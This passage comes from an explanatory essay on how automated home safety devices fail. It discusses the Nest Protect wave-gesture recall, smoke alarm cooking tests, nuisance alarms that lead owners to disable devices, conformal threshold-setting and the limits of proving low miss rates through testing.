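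A manufacturer can report the miss rate for each group, in addition to filming cooks in wheelchairs and toddlers on the floor. Burton suggests that safety requirements could also limit how failures are distributed, for example by capping consecutive errors or requiring equal error rates across classes of input. The train's detector would meet a target of 99.99% average accuracy but fail a requirement of equal error rates. An equal-error requirement, like worst-group training, only protects groups that someone has thought to list.

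### Conditions that change after the sale

A rule can start to fail more often without any change to its software. In the formula above, fail(*x*) stays the same while *P*(*x*) changes, because readings that used to be rare become more common. Burton lists this distributional shift among the causes of insufficiencies.

Suppose a rule catches every pan fire except those in woks, and 1% of pan fires start in woks when the product goes on sale. If woks become popular and their share of fires rises to 5%, the miss rate also rises from 1% to 5%. The miss rate could also rise if grease builds up on a camera lens, a new cleaning spray gives off vapour near a gas sensor, or an induction hob replaces electric coils. Some changes affect one kitchen at a time, while others affect many at once. On Thanksgiving, for example, many people cook dishes they rarely cook on other days. If a rule fails when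 people deep-fry turkeys, many of its misses for the year will happen that afternoon.

*Planning for Mistakes* says that measurements from customers' homes estimate the real error rate better than a laboratory test does, but it cautions that future mistakes may differ from today's in frequency or severity. A miss rate therefore describes a particular set of kitchens over a particular period, and it may no longer apply to a household that replaces its cooktop.

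### Situations that look alike to a sensor

Some failures would remain even with unlimited training data. If burnt toast and a smouldering cushion produce the same reading, a rule that receives only that reading must treat them the same way, so it either raises a false alarm for all such toast or misses all such cushions.

The better choice depends on how often that reading means a hazard. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the device should act when one in 1,000 occasions with that reading is a hazard, but not when only one in 100,000 is. In the second case, it will miss every smouldering cushion that gives this reading, even though the rule is correct by that standard.

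More recordings from the same sensor cannot solve this. The manufacturer needs a measurement that differs between the two situations, such as how fast the temperature is rising. It also has to consider whether the situations can still be told apart in an emergency, when people and objects may move in unusual ways. A smoke alarm that Nest Labs recalled in 2014 had this problem.

### The Nest Protect recall

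Nest began selling the Nest Protect, a combined smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, in November 2013. Burnt toast often sets off smoke alarms, so Nest let people silence the alarm by waving an arm beneath it, according to The Tech's *Nest labs stops selling high-tech smoke detector* (2014). IEEE Spectrum's *Nest Labs Suspends Sale of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Detector until Software Fixed* reported that this feature, Nest Wave, worked from 0.6 to 2.4 metres away.

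A patent application by Matsuoka, Minich and colleagues (2015), *Systems and Methods for Processing Ultrasonic Inputs*, describes how a smoke alarm can recognise a hand wave. A wide-angle infrared sensor detects movement, and an ultrasonic sensor with a narrower field checks whether someone is near the alarm by comparing current echoes with a stored model of the room. The software then measures the size and duration of the swings in the infrared signal. If the swings meet predefined criteria and two of them match closely enough, the software treats the movement as a wave and silences the alarm. In one version, a wave during an early warning also stops the full alarm from sounding when the smoke gets thicker.

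An alarm with this design could plausibly respond to someone beating at flames with a towel as if they were waving away the smoke from toast, since both involve moving an arm back and forth near the alarm. But the application does not establish what went wrong in the product, because Google filed it in July 2014, after the recall, and it may include improvements that the recalled units lacked.

Nest found the problem in its own laboratory. In a letter reproduced in Business Insider's *Nest Has Halted Sales Of Its Smoke Detector Because Of A Safety Issue*, chief executive Tony Fadell wrote that tests had revealed a "unique combination of circumstances" in which someone might activate Nest Wave unintentionally and delay the alarm in a real fire. He did not describe the circumstances in the letter. IEEE Spectrum, citing the New York Times, reported that the software could mistake movement near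 the alarm for a deliberate wave.

On 3 April 2014 Nest disclosed the problem, stopped selling the alarm and sent out a software update that turned the feature off. Technicians at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission spent several weeks examining the fix before the agency announced a formal recall, according to Time's *Nest’s Smoke Detector ‘Recall’ Doesn’t Mean You Need to Send Yours Back*. The agency's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (21 May 2014) covered about 440,000 units and warned that activity near the alarm during a fire could keep it from sounding immediately. Nest had received no reports of incidents, injuries or property damage.

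The absence of reports is only weak evidence that no alarm ever sounded late. The product had been on sale for less than five months, and few units would have been near a fire in that time. Someone whose alarm sounded a minute late might not have noticed, or might have assumed the smoke took that long to reach the ceiling. And if a chance movement silenced an alarm set off by burnt toast, the owner had no reason to complain.

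The AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving automated systems, includes the case as incident 466. One report there, ReadWrite's *Why Nest’s Smoke Detector Fail Is Actually A Win For Everyone* (2014), attributes the fault to a bug in the gesture algorithm. Neither the recall notice nor the press coverage describes the recogniser as machine-learned, and the predefined criteria in the patent application suggest that engineers set its rules by hand. The recall is therefore best treated as an algorithmic failure that has the same structure as a failure of a learned rule, because a program turned sensor readings into an action, could be wrong under particular conditions, and ran on every unit.

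### The failure rate during a fire

The gesture recogniser was most dangerous during a fire, which also changes how people move. They may run past the alarm, wave to others or try to put out the flames. The fire can therefore make the recogniser more likely to fail.

Nobody has published figures for how often chance movements silenced alarms, but an invented example shows how an average can hide the problem. Suppose 10,000 alarms go off, 100 of them for fires, and chance movements silence 1% of the alarms for harmless smoke and 20% of the alarms for fires. The overall rate of silenced alarms is then only about 1.2%.

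| Reason for the alarm | Alarms | Silenced by chance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless smoke | 9,900 | 99 | 1% |
| Fire | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All alarms | 10,000 | 119 | 1.19% |

The average over all alarms is 1.19%, about a seventeenth of the rate during fires. A tester who recorded only burnt toast would measure 1%. The rate could also be lower during fires than during burnt toast, because in a fire at night, with everyone asleep, there may be no movement near the alarm until it has woken somebody. A tester cannot tell from the average which is the case.

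Even a rate measured over fires alone, as in the second row, hides differences among the fires. Thick smoke could block a stove guard's camera sooner in a fast fire than in a slow one, and an electrical fire could cut off the guard's power. In both cases the device would be more likely to fail in the fires that leave the least time to escape. The miss rate could be 1% across all fires and much higher among the worst of them.

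*Planning for Mistakes* considers the extreme case, a deliberate attacker. A sticker on a station platform could make a train's detector report an obstacle over and over, so a model with 99.99% accuracy in a test could be wrong most of the time in use. A fire also changes which inputs reach the device, though not deliberately. The chapter concludes that designers should assume mistakes will happen but not expect to predict how often. Burton keeps a numerical target but holds that a measured rate can only approximate the real one, because it depends on how many critical events the sample happens to contain. For a household device, Burton's approach seems more useful, provided that the manufacturer says which hazards it counted. Without any number, a buyer could not tell a device that misses 1% of known types of pan fire from one that misses half.

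### One flaw in every unit

A flaw in shared software affects every unit from the day of sale. Once Nest had found the problem in its laboratory, it had to assume that all 440,000 alarms had it. A manufacturer that found a worn relay in one cooktop would learn much less about the others, though a bad batch of relays can also fail together.

Redundancy is less effective for the same reason. In the example of the million cooktops, a device with a 1% miss rate misses 40 of the fleet's 4,000 hazards a year. If every household added a second device whose misses were independent of the first, both would miss the same hazard about 0.4 times a year across the fleet. A second copy of the same device with the same view of the stove would leave the number at 40. A device from another manufacturer should do better, but perhaps not by much. *Planning for Mistakes* reports that even separately written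 versions of a program often fail on many of the same inputs, and that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. If the second device missed half of the hazards that the first one missed, 20 would remain, 50 times as many as if the misses were independent.

A single repair can also fix a flaw that many units share. Nest could turn off the Nest Wave gesture remotely, without asking owners to send back their alarms. But the gesture was on by default, and the update only reached alarms that were connected to the internet and linked to a Nest account. The Consumer Product Safety Commission asked owners of other units to connect them, and asked everyone to check in the app that the setting was off and greyed out. The owners of alarms that the update did not reach may have been the least likely to hear about the problem online.

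Nest originally planned to bring the gesture back after more testing. The alarm went back on sale in June 2014 without it, and a spokesperson said the company was still looking into a solution (The Next Web, *Nest reintroduces its Protect smoke alarm with lower $99 price*, 2014). According to Google, people silence the second-generation model from a phone app. People in a fire are much less likely to tap the right button by accident than to wave an arm.

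A connected fleet also lets a manufacturer measure how often rare events happen, which would otherwise take a very large study. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nest Protect returns, without problematic hand-gesture control* reports that Nest analysed records from what it said were hundreds of thousands of connected alarms, and found that 0.15% of homes had a carbon monoxide event in a given month. But a leak that an alarm missed would not appear in these records, and an alarm that somebody silenced by accident during a fire could look just like one that somebody silenced on purpose over burnt toast.

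## Setting the balance between missed hazards and false alarms

A manufacturer can make a device miss fewer hazards by lowering its threshold, but the device will then raise more false alarms. Elkan's cost-based method calculates where to set the threshold, but it treats the cost of a false alarm as fixed, which leaves out how people react to false alarms. People who are tired of false alarms from a smoke alarm take the battery out, and the alarm then misses every fire.

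Few smoke alarms use anything like a learned rule. Cleary (2016) examined 45 models in *A Study on the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms*, and only six had user guides that suggested anything more elaborate than a fixed sensitivity. But smoke alarm makers have to balance missed hazards against false alarms, as the maker of a learned stove guard does, and laboratories have measured the results for much longer in smoke alarms.

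### The hamburger test

UL 217 is the US standard for smoke alarms. In 2015 the panel responsible for it added two fire tests, one with flaming and one with smouldering polyurethane foam, a common filling in modern sofas. According to NIST's *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires*, the panel worried that these tests would make alarms too sensitive, so it added a cooking test to limit false alarms. New alarms have had to pass all three since mid-2024, though manufacturers may still sell old stock.

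UL Standards & Engagement's *UL Smoke Alarm Standards Required by 2025 NFPA Fire Alarm and Signaling* (2024) describes a cooking test in which a laboratory broils frozen hamburger patties in an electric range ten feet (about three metres) from the alarm. The laboratory measures obscuration, the percentage of a light beam that the smoke blocks over one foot. The alarm must stay silent until the hamburger smoke exceeds 1.5% per foot. In the fire tests, it must sound before the smoke reaches 5% per foot from flaming foam or 12% from smouldering foam. Cleary describes the 1.5% limit as a somewhat subjective choice, apparently meant to challenge the alarms then on sale.

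Cleary put 45 smoke alarm models through three trials of each test, and none met all the requirements. Six models sounded in time in every trial of both fire tests, but all six also sounded too early in every hamburger trial. Five models stayed silent for long enough in every hamburger trial, but each failed all three trials of one of the fire tests.

The type of sensor explains much of this pattern. An ionisation alarm reacts when smoke particles disturb a small electric current, and it works well for flaming fires. A photoelectric alarm reacts to light scattered by the particles and is better at detecting smouldering fires. Three of the four models that had both sensors passed both fire tests, but none passed any hamburger trial.

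One photoelectric model did not sound in any of the room trials, including those with fires. It would have been the best alarm in the study if judged on cooking smoke alone, which is a good reason to keep the cooking and fire tests together.

### Newer alarms and other foods

By 2024 some models had passed the new tests. *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements* (Mensch, Veley and Cleary, 2024) compared four of them with six older models in a mock kitchen. The researchers cooked ten kinds of food until well done, without letting any catch fire, and ran 120 tests, half with the range hood on. The table shows the share of tests in which an alarm sounded.

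| Food | New alarms | Older ionisation | Older photoelectric | Older dual-sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fried bacon, hood off | 83% | 92% | 75% | 67% |
| Fried hamburger, hood off | 71% | 58% | 25% | 25% |
| Dark toast, hood off | 50% | 100% | 0% | 58% |
| Broiled hamburgers, hood off | 46% | 75% | 17% | 50% |
| All ten foods, hood off | 31% | 43% | 12% | 21% |
| All ten foods, hood on | 8% | 9% | 8% | 12% |

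Mensch and colleagues conclude that the new alarms as a group were "not clearly superior" at avoiding false alarms from cooking. The new alarms did better than the older ionisation alarms with the hood off, but worse than the older photoelectric ones. They had passed a hamburger test, yet they sounded in nearly half of the broiled-hamburger tests, probably because the mock kitchen was much smaller than the standard test room and the alarms hung closer to the oven.

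An alarm's response to one food is a poor guide to its response to another. The new alarms sounded for fried hamburgers at an average obscuration of 0.5% per foot, a third of the level at which they had to stay silent for broiled hamburgers. Cleary found that toasting bread set off ionisation alarms while producing almost no measurable obscuration, so a limit expressed as obscuration does little to prevent false alarms from toast. A maker who tuned a learned rule until it passed the broiled-hamburger test could expect similar false alarms from bacon.

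NIST nevertheless considers the standard a success, on the grounds that the new alarms respond to more kinds of fire without raising more false alarms. That seems fair, but the 2024 study contained no fires, so the claim about better detection rests on the alarms having passed the certification tests. The group average is also an unreliable guide for buyers, since with the hood off, the new models sounded in anywhere from 17% to 52% of tests.

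Placing an alarm farther from the cooking reduces false alarms without any change to the alarm itself. One older model sounded in 32% of the hood-off tests from the main row on the ceiling, while two more units of the same model, placed closer to the cooking, sounded in 83% and 93%. The US fire alarm code therefore requires most alarms to be at least 10 feet from a fixed cooking appliance, and between 10 and 20 feet it allows only models that have passed the cooking test. The disadvantage of greater distance is that smoke from a real kitchen fire also takes longer to reach the alarm.

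### How false alarms become misses

Compared with a missed fire, a false alarm does no harm at the time, but it does harm later if it leads the owner to disable the alarm.

Three in four home fires reported between 2018 and 2022 broke out in homes with smoke alarms, but in 16% of cases the alarms did not work, according to a 2024 National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) report cited by UL Standards & Engagement. Of the alarms that failed, 35% had missing or disconnected batteries, and another 6% had lost mains power through a fault, a shut-off or a disconnection. In a fact sheet based on its 2015 report, NFPA had put the share with missing or disconnected batteries at 46% and named nuisance alarms as the leading reason for disconnection. The decline is encouraging, but neither figure shows how many owners removed or disconnected the batteries because of nuisance alarms.

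Most deaths in home fires occur in homes with no smoke alarm or no working one, according to an NFPA press release reprinted as Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024). OCFA, a fire authority in California, quotes NFPA's 2024 figure of about 43% of deaths for homes without any alarm. The *2025 Fatality Report* from North Carolina's fire marshal (NC OSFM) shows a similar pattern, with 84 deaths (52.8% of the total) where alarms were absent or not working and only 15 with a confirmed working alarm.

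NFPA reports that working alarms reduce the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%. People who maintain their alarms may also be more careful with fire in other ways, so the alarms may not account for the whole reduction.

To see how annoyance affects safety, let *d* be the share of owners who disable the device and *m* the share of hazards that a working device misses. A disabled device misses everything, so

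effective miss rate = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *m*

The table applies this to two invented alarms, one more sensitive than the other.

| Alarm | Owners who disable it | Miss rate when working | Effective miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 20% | 1% | 20.8% |
| Less sensitive | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |

In a laboratory, the sensitive alarm would miss 10 fires in 1,000 and the less sensitive one would miss 50. In homes, the sensitive alarm would miss 208 and the less sensitive one about 98. The less sensitive alarm would have to miss 16.6% of fires when working to miss as many in homes as the sensitive one.

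An annoying alarm could plausibly lead 20% of its owners to disable it, but 20% would be too high an estimate for alarms in general. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) published a survey of 1,060 households in which interviewers tested the alarms themselves. It estimated that 16% of households have no functional alarm, give or take three percentage points. Nearly all of these households had alarms that did not work, and only about 1% had none installed. The 16% covers both smoke and carbon monoxide alarms, and includes alarms whose batteries simply ran down.

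The formula also assumes that households that disable their alarms have no more fires than others. This is doubtful, because a household that fries food often will have more false alarms and probably more pan fires. If the 20% who disable the sensitive alarm have three times as many fires per household as the rest, they account for 43% of all fires, and the effective miss rate rises from 20.8% to about 43%. For safety, *d* should be the share of fires that occur in homes with a disabled alarm, which can be much larger than the share of owners who disable it.

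The device's design also affects *d*. NFPA's older report *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* found that hardwired alarms operated in 94% of fires large enough to trigger them, compared with 81% for battery-powered ones. Hardwired alarms are harder to disable, although they may also be more common in newer homes. A button that silences the alarm for a few minutes gives the owner an alternative to removing the battery. Nest's wave gesture served the same purpose until the company found that it might also silence the alarm in a fire.

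Disabled devices are easy to overlook. A third of the households in the CPSC survey never tested their smoke alarms, and 16% believed that all their alarms worked when at least one had a problem. A connected stove guard could report that its owner had unplugged it. The manufacturer could then estimate *d* for the fleet, which it cannot do from laboratory tests.

All this raises the cost of a false alarm in Elkan's formula. In the cooktop example, a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, and a household meets a hazard once in 250 years on average. The expected number of hazards over a device's remaining ten years of service is therefore 0.04. If each false alarm has a 1% chance of making the owner bypass the device permanently, it adds an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.04 × 10,000 = 4 to the original cost of 1. Most of the cost of a false alarm then comes from future fires that the bypassed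 device would not prevent, and the threshold rises from about 0.0001 to about 0.0005.

### A threshold that guarantees a miss rate

A manufacturer may prefer to set the miss rate first and then see how many false alarms it has to accept. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) does this for fire-detecting cameras with a method called split conformal prediction. The method needs only scores that tend to be higher for hazards, which don't have to be calibrated probabilities, and a set of recorded hazards that were not used in training.

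Suppose there are *n* such hazards and the manufacturer wants to miss at most a share *α* of future ones. It runs the detector on the *n* recordings and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. It then calculates

*k* = *α* × (*n* + 1), rounded down

and uses the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold. The device acts on any score at or above it.

The proof assumes that the next hazard is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that nothing distinguishes it from them statistically. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. The device misses it only if its score is below the *k*-th lowest recorded score, which is true of *k* of those places. The chance of a miss is therefore at most *k*/(*n* + 1), and the rounding keeps that at or below *α*. With 99 recorded hazards and a target of 5%, for example, *k* is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest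 score.

Sandireddy tested this on D-Fire, a public collection of images with fire, smoke, both or neither. The study used two small detectors that others had trained, and 4,306 test images. Each detector draws boxes around regions that resemble fire or smoke and gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. The simplest way to get one score per image is to take the highest confidence.

At a fixed threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and the other missed 8.4%. Nobody could have known this from the threshold itself, which was the same for both. Sandireddy then split the images at random into two halves, set the threshold on one half and measured errors on the other, and repeated this 200 times. These are the results with the simplest score:

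| Threshold | YOLOv8n misses | YOLOv8n false alarms | YOLOv5s misses | YOLOv5s false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| Fixed at 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Set for 5% misses | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Set for 1% misses | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

The method met its targets on average. To keep misses to 5%, one detector typically needed a threshold of 0.277 and the other 0.420, so 0.5 was too high for both. Cutting misses from 5% to 1% multiplied false alarms by four or five.

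Sandireddy also tried two other ways of scoring an image. The first, called noisy-OR, combines the confidences *c* of the three strongest boxes:

score = 1 − (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂) × (1 − *c*₃)

With noisy-OR, three boxes at 0.3 give a score of about 0.66, so several weak signs can add up to an alarm. Another score ignores very small boxes, assuming they are usually noise. Across the three scores, false alarms ranged from 1.2% to 3.0% at the 5% target and from 6.7% to 21.9% at the 1% target. Noisy-OR had the fewest false alarms at the 5% target. Ignoring small boxes worked worst at the 1% target, because some of the hardest images contain only a distant fire or a thin plume of smoke.

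### Hazards that the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee, like the miss rate, is an average over all hazards. With the threshold set for 5% misses, the detectors missed less than 1% of the images that showed both fire and smoke, but 8.2% and 8.6% of those that showed smoke alone. A stove guard needs the lower miss rate on smoke alone, because that is what the camera sees while there is still time to cut the power. Sandireddy plans to calibrate a separate threshold for each category. A manufacturer that wanted the 5% target to hold for smoke alone could do the same, but would need a separate set of recorded hazards for each category.

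No useful threshold would have caught some of the fires. In the worst misses, the detector drew no box even at a confidence of 0.001, so the image scored zero. These misses included a tiny fire on the horizon at sunset and a faint plume in haze. A few were arguably not errors, such as steam from a power plant's cooling towers labelled as smoke. If 2% of real hazards score zero, the only way to miss fewer than 2% is to set the threshold at zero, and then the alarm sounds for every image. Only a better detector or another sensor can help catch the hazards that score zero.

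The number of recorded hazards sets another limit. If *k* rounds down to zero, there is no score to use as a threshold, and the method again sounds the alarm for everything. To avoid this, *n* must be at least 1/*α* − 1:

| Target miss rate | Recorded hazards needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 |

These have to be separate hazards. A thousand clips from six fires don't count as a thousand hazards, because a clip from a seventh fire is not exchangeable with them. NIST's sensor study included 39 experiments that ended in ignition, enough for a target of 2.5% at best. In the million-cooktop example, 4,000 hazards occur across the fleet each year, so collecting 9,999 would take two and a half years even if the manufacturer recorded and correctly labelled every one.

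Even with the minimum number of hazards, the true miss rate can exceed the target. With 99 hazards and a 1% target, the threshold is the lowest score in the set. The chance that the set contains none of the hardest 1% of hazards is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%, and the true miss rate is then above 1%. The guarantee remains correct because it averages over all the calibration sets that the manufacturer might have collected. But the manufacturer collects one set, chooses one threshold and installs it in every unit. Sandireddy mentions an alternative, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which needs more data but makes the guarantee hold with high probability for the set actually collected.

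Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in a home. Fires recorded in a laboratory can show how the device will perform on more fires in that laboratory, but the guarantee no longer holds once conditions in customers' kitchens differ from those in the recordings. The method can still be useful, since a fixed threshold of 0.5 comes with no guarantee in any kitchen. A manufacturer could recalibrate with recordings of hazards in homes, if it can get them.

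### False alarms per day

A camera that checks one image a minute checks 1,440 a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, the lowest that Sandireddy measured at the 5% target, it would raise about 17 false alarms a day. At 6.7%, the lowest rate for the 1% target, it would raise about 96. To raise only one a month, it would need a rate of about 0.002% per image, roughly 500 times lower than 1.2%.

The real number of false alarms could be very different from 17 a day. Consecutive images of the same kitchen are nearly identical, so the errors would come in long runs. One false alarm in the study came from a warm wall lamp in a bedroom. A lamp like that might set off an alarm in every image while it was on, while a home without one might go weeks without a false alarm. Many of the D-Fire images also show outdoor scenes, and those without fire often contain things that resemble it, such as fog over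 a forest or clouds over mountains. In a kitchen, the camera would see steam and frying instead. An owner who did get 17 false alarms a day would unplug the camera within a week, and it would then miss every fire.

Requiring a detection to appear in several images before raising an alarm can prevent many false alarms. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, tested a fire detector on 49 video clips. When a detection in any single frame counted as an alarm, the detector found all 24 fires but raised false alarms on 13 of the 25 harmless clips. The researchers then added filters for confidence, size and colour, and required a detection to persist over several consecutive frames. With these changes, the detector raised one false alarm and missed one fire.

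That looks like an excellent trade, although one miss in 24 is compatible with a true miss rate from near zero to about 21%. Persistence helps against brief errors, such as a passing cloud of steam, but not against a wall lamp, which is still there in the next frame. It also adds a delay of a few seconds, which hardly matters for a security camera, but a camera watching a pan of oil has only about a minute and a half to act.

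The filters were much less successful without video. On D-Fire's still images, they reduced false alarms from 19.4% to 8.9% but also cut the share of fire and smoke images detected from 89.7% to 53.6%. The colour check alone accounted for more than half of the lost detections. Dumitru and Spînu argue that still images are an unfair test because they designed the filters to work with confirmation over time.

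Their unfiltered detector missed 10.3% of the hazards in these images and raised false alarms on 19.4% of the harmless images. At a similar miss rate, Sandireddy's two detectors raised false alarms on no more than 1.5% of the same harmless images. A better detector can reduce both kinds of error, while adjusting a threshold only trades one for the other, and here the choice of detector made far more difference.

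### Declining to decide

Besides acting or doing nothing, the device can abstain and leave the decision to someone or something else. The classic version is the reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed for pattern recognition in 1970.

In the simplest case, a wrong decision costs 1 and abstaining costs *r*. If the probability of a hazard is *p*, choosing the likelier answer is wrong with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*). The device should therefore abstain when

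min(*p*, 1 − *p*) > *r*

If the penalty for abstaining is 0.1, for example, the device decides when *p* is below 10% or above 90% and abstains in between. If the penalty is 0.5 or more, the device should never abstain, because a coin toss is wrong only half the time.

Abstaining works well for sorting post or reading X-rays, where a person takes over the rejected cases and the cost of abstaining, *r*, is the cost of that person's time. At night or in an empty kitchen, nobody takes over, so *r* depends on what the device does in the meantime.

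A stove can switch itself off at any time without causing harm, provided that the pan is not already about to ignite, so power off is its safe state. Abstaining therefore means cutting the power whenever the device cannot tell whether there is a hazard. This stops the heat if there is a hazard, even if nobody is home, and delays the meal if there is none. The device leaves the power on only when it is confident that there is no hazard.

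A smoke alarm has no safe state to fall back on when its readings are ambiguous. If it stays silent, a sleeping family cannot distinguish that silence from an all-clear. If it sounds, they hear an ordinary alarm, and someone may disable it. A quieter warning or a phone message can help when somebody is awake, but is little use when everyone is asleep.

The effective miss rate depends on what a device does when it abstains. Suppose a device abstains on 20% of hazards and misses 1% of the others. A smoke alarm that abstains by staying silent misses 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 20.8% of fires. A stove that abstains by cutting the power misses only 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.8% of hazards. A maker who counted only the cases the device decided would report a 1% miss rate for both, leaving out nearly all of the smoke alarm's misses.

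Even on a stove, abstaining does some harm, because it also interrupts safe sessions. The million cooktops in the earlier example, with a 1% miss rate, miss 40 hazards a year. If half of those misses happen in situations that the device could recognise as unfamiliar, cutting the power in all such situations would prevent 20 misses a year. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as an interrupted meal, preventing 20 misses justifies up to 200,000 interruptions a year. That is one in every 2,000 sessions, or about one meal per household every five years. A device that classified one session in 100 as unfamiliar would interrupt four million meals a year, doing far more harm than it prevented.

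If the true miss rate is 30% rather than 1%, the fleet would miss 1,200 hazards a year, and preventing half of them would justify up to six million interruptions, or six per household. Abstention is therefore most valuable to a manufacturer that does not yet know how its rule performs in real kitchens, as long as owners do not bypass the device because of six interruptions a year.

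## How far testing can show that failures are rare

To measure how often its rule fails to act in time, a manufacturer has to set fire to pans under the sensors and count the failures. Such fires are slow and expensive to stage, so a manufacturer can stage only a limited number, which limits how rare the test can show failures to be.

### Sixty experiments in a mock kitchen

In NIST's 60 cooktop experiments, Mensch and colleagues heated oils and foods on an electric coil, on a gas burner or in an electric oven, while 16 sensors in the duct measured gases, smoke, temperature and humidity. The runs imitated either unattended or ordinary cooking, and 39 of the 60 ended in ignition.

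The team tried fixed thresholds, on either a single sensor or the ratio between two, and neural networks that took the readings of a selected pair of sensors. The sensor for volatile organic compounds was the best single predictor, and all the best ratios and networks included it. Some combinations did as well as a single sensor or better.

Ngai and colleagues also report that the 16-sensor detector with fixed thresholds predicted fires much less well when the range hood was off or the cooktop burned gas. A sensor in the duct relies on the hood to draw fumes up to it, and many people cook with the hood off. In a note to their article, Mensch and colleagues add that the long-term performance of such sensors under typical kitchen conditions may need further research. Some ordinary cooking is also hard to tell from the start of a fire. Blackened fish, for example, requires an extremely hot pan,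 and the readings can resemble those from oil about to ignite.

### What an accuracy of 96.9% counts

In *Prevention of Cooktop Ignition Using Detection and Multi-Step Machine Learning Algorithms*, Tam, Fu and colleagues (2020) compared three learned classifiers using about 200,000 data points from the same 60 experiments. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains a classifier on all cases but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until every case has been left out once. For a stove, each case should be a whole experiment. If it were a single data point, the training set would include readings from moments before and after it, and the test would be far too easy.

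The best of the three was a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. It reached 96.9%, and a multi-step version did better.

Published descriptions of the study differ on what this percentage measures. In the abstract, it is an overall accuracy on pre-ignition conditions. In the highlights of the journal article by Tam and colleagues, it is the share of data points with hazardous conditions that the model can predict. If it is an accuracy over all the data, the model got about 6,200 data points wrong, and some of those errors may be false alarms. If it is a share of the hazardous points, the model missed 3.1% of them, and the figure doesn't measure false alarms.

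Neither version gives the number of fires missed. Each experiment contributed about 3,300 data points on average. If the hazardous phase made up a tenth of each recording, or about 330 points, 6,200 errors would be enough for the model to miss 18 of the 39 fires entirely. The errors could also be spread evenly, with about 100 in each experiment around the moment when ordinary heat becomes a hazard, in which case the model might detect each fire slightly late and miss none. Or they could all be false alarms in the 21 harmless runs. If the percentage refers to hazardous points only, the range is much narrower, because 3.1% of the hazardous points in 39 fires of equal length is about as many as one fire contains.

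A better count would cover the fires that the model recognised early enough for a shut-off to work and the ordinary meals that it interrupted. Anyone can still make that count from NIST's *Time Series Data from Sensors in the Duct Above a Kitchen Cooktop*, which contains the readings from all 60 experiments. But leave-one-out testing evaluates 60 slightly different models, and the model that a manufacturer would install would be trained on all 60 experiments, leaving no fires to test it on.

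A model can be accurate overall and still miss many fires. *Uncertainty measurement for complex event prediction in safety-critical systems* (2024) compares several methods on a data set of temperature, smoke and flame readings. One probabilistic model was 81.14% accurate but detected only 55.68% of the fires. An improved version was 81.43% accurate but detected the same share of fires, so its higher accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms.

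### The zero-failure bound

Even if a rule caught all 39 of NIST's ignitions, its miss rate could still be well above zero. A rule that misses one fire in 50 has a 45% chance of catching 39 in a row.

If a rule misses a share *m* of hazards, and the test hazards are independent, its chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

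(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

and solving for *m* gives

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For small *m*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *m* is close to −*m*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. With 39 ignitions, the exact formula gives 7.4% and the approximation 7.7%. A rule that misses 7.4% of fires would pass the test one time in 20.

| Miss rate to rule out | Ignitions needed, with no miss |
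|---|---|
| 7.4% | 39 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A laboratory that burned ten pans every working day would need about 12 years for the last row, which is three times the number of recordings that a conformal threshold requires for the same miss rate. A single miss makes things worse. One miss in 39 raises the bound from 7.4% to 11.6%, and a laboratory aiming for 0.01% would have to continue to about 47,000 ignitions. (Hardware that stops most of the fires the rule misses would allow a weaker bound, and so a shorter test.)

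The bound assumes that the test fires are a fair sample of the fires in customers' kitchens. If a share *u* of real fires is of a kind that the laboratory never staged, the rule might miss every one of those, and the most the test can show is

miss rate ≤ *u* + (1 − *u*) × bound

If only 1% of real fires fall outside a test of 30,000 ignitions, the bound is 1.01%, about 100 times the one in the table. A test of about 300 ignitions that fairly represented real kitchens would give a similar bound.

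False alarms are far easier to test for. Ruling out a rate of one per 1,000 safe sessions takes about 3,000 sessions without a false alarm. Eight households with 400 cooking sessions each per year would complete that many in a year.

### The classic arguments from 1993

By the same arithmetic, aircraft software would need much longer testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. That is one failure in ten billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait for a single failure would still be about 114 years.

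Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate, which still requires a test long enough for the rare faults to appear. The second is to have several teams write separate versions of the program, but proving that the versions almost never fail together takes as long as proving that a single program almost never fails.

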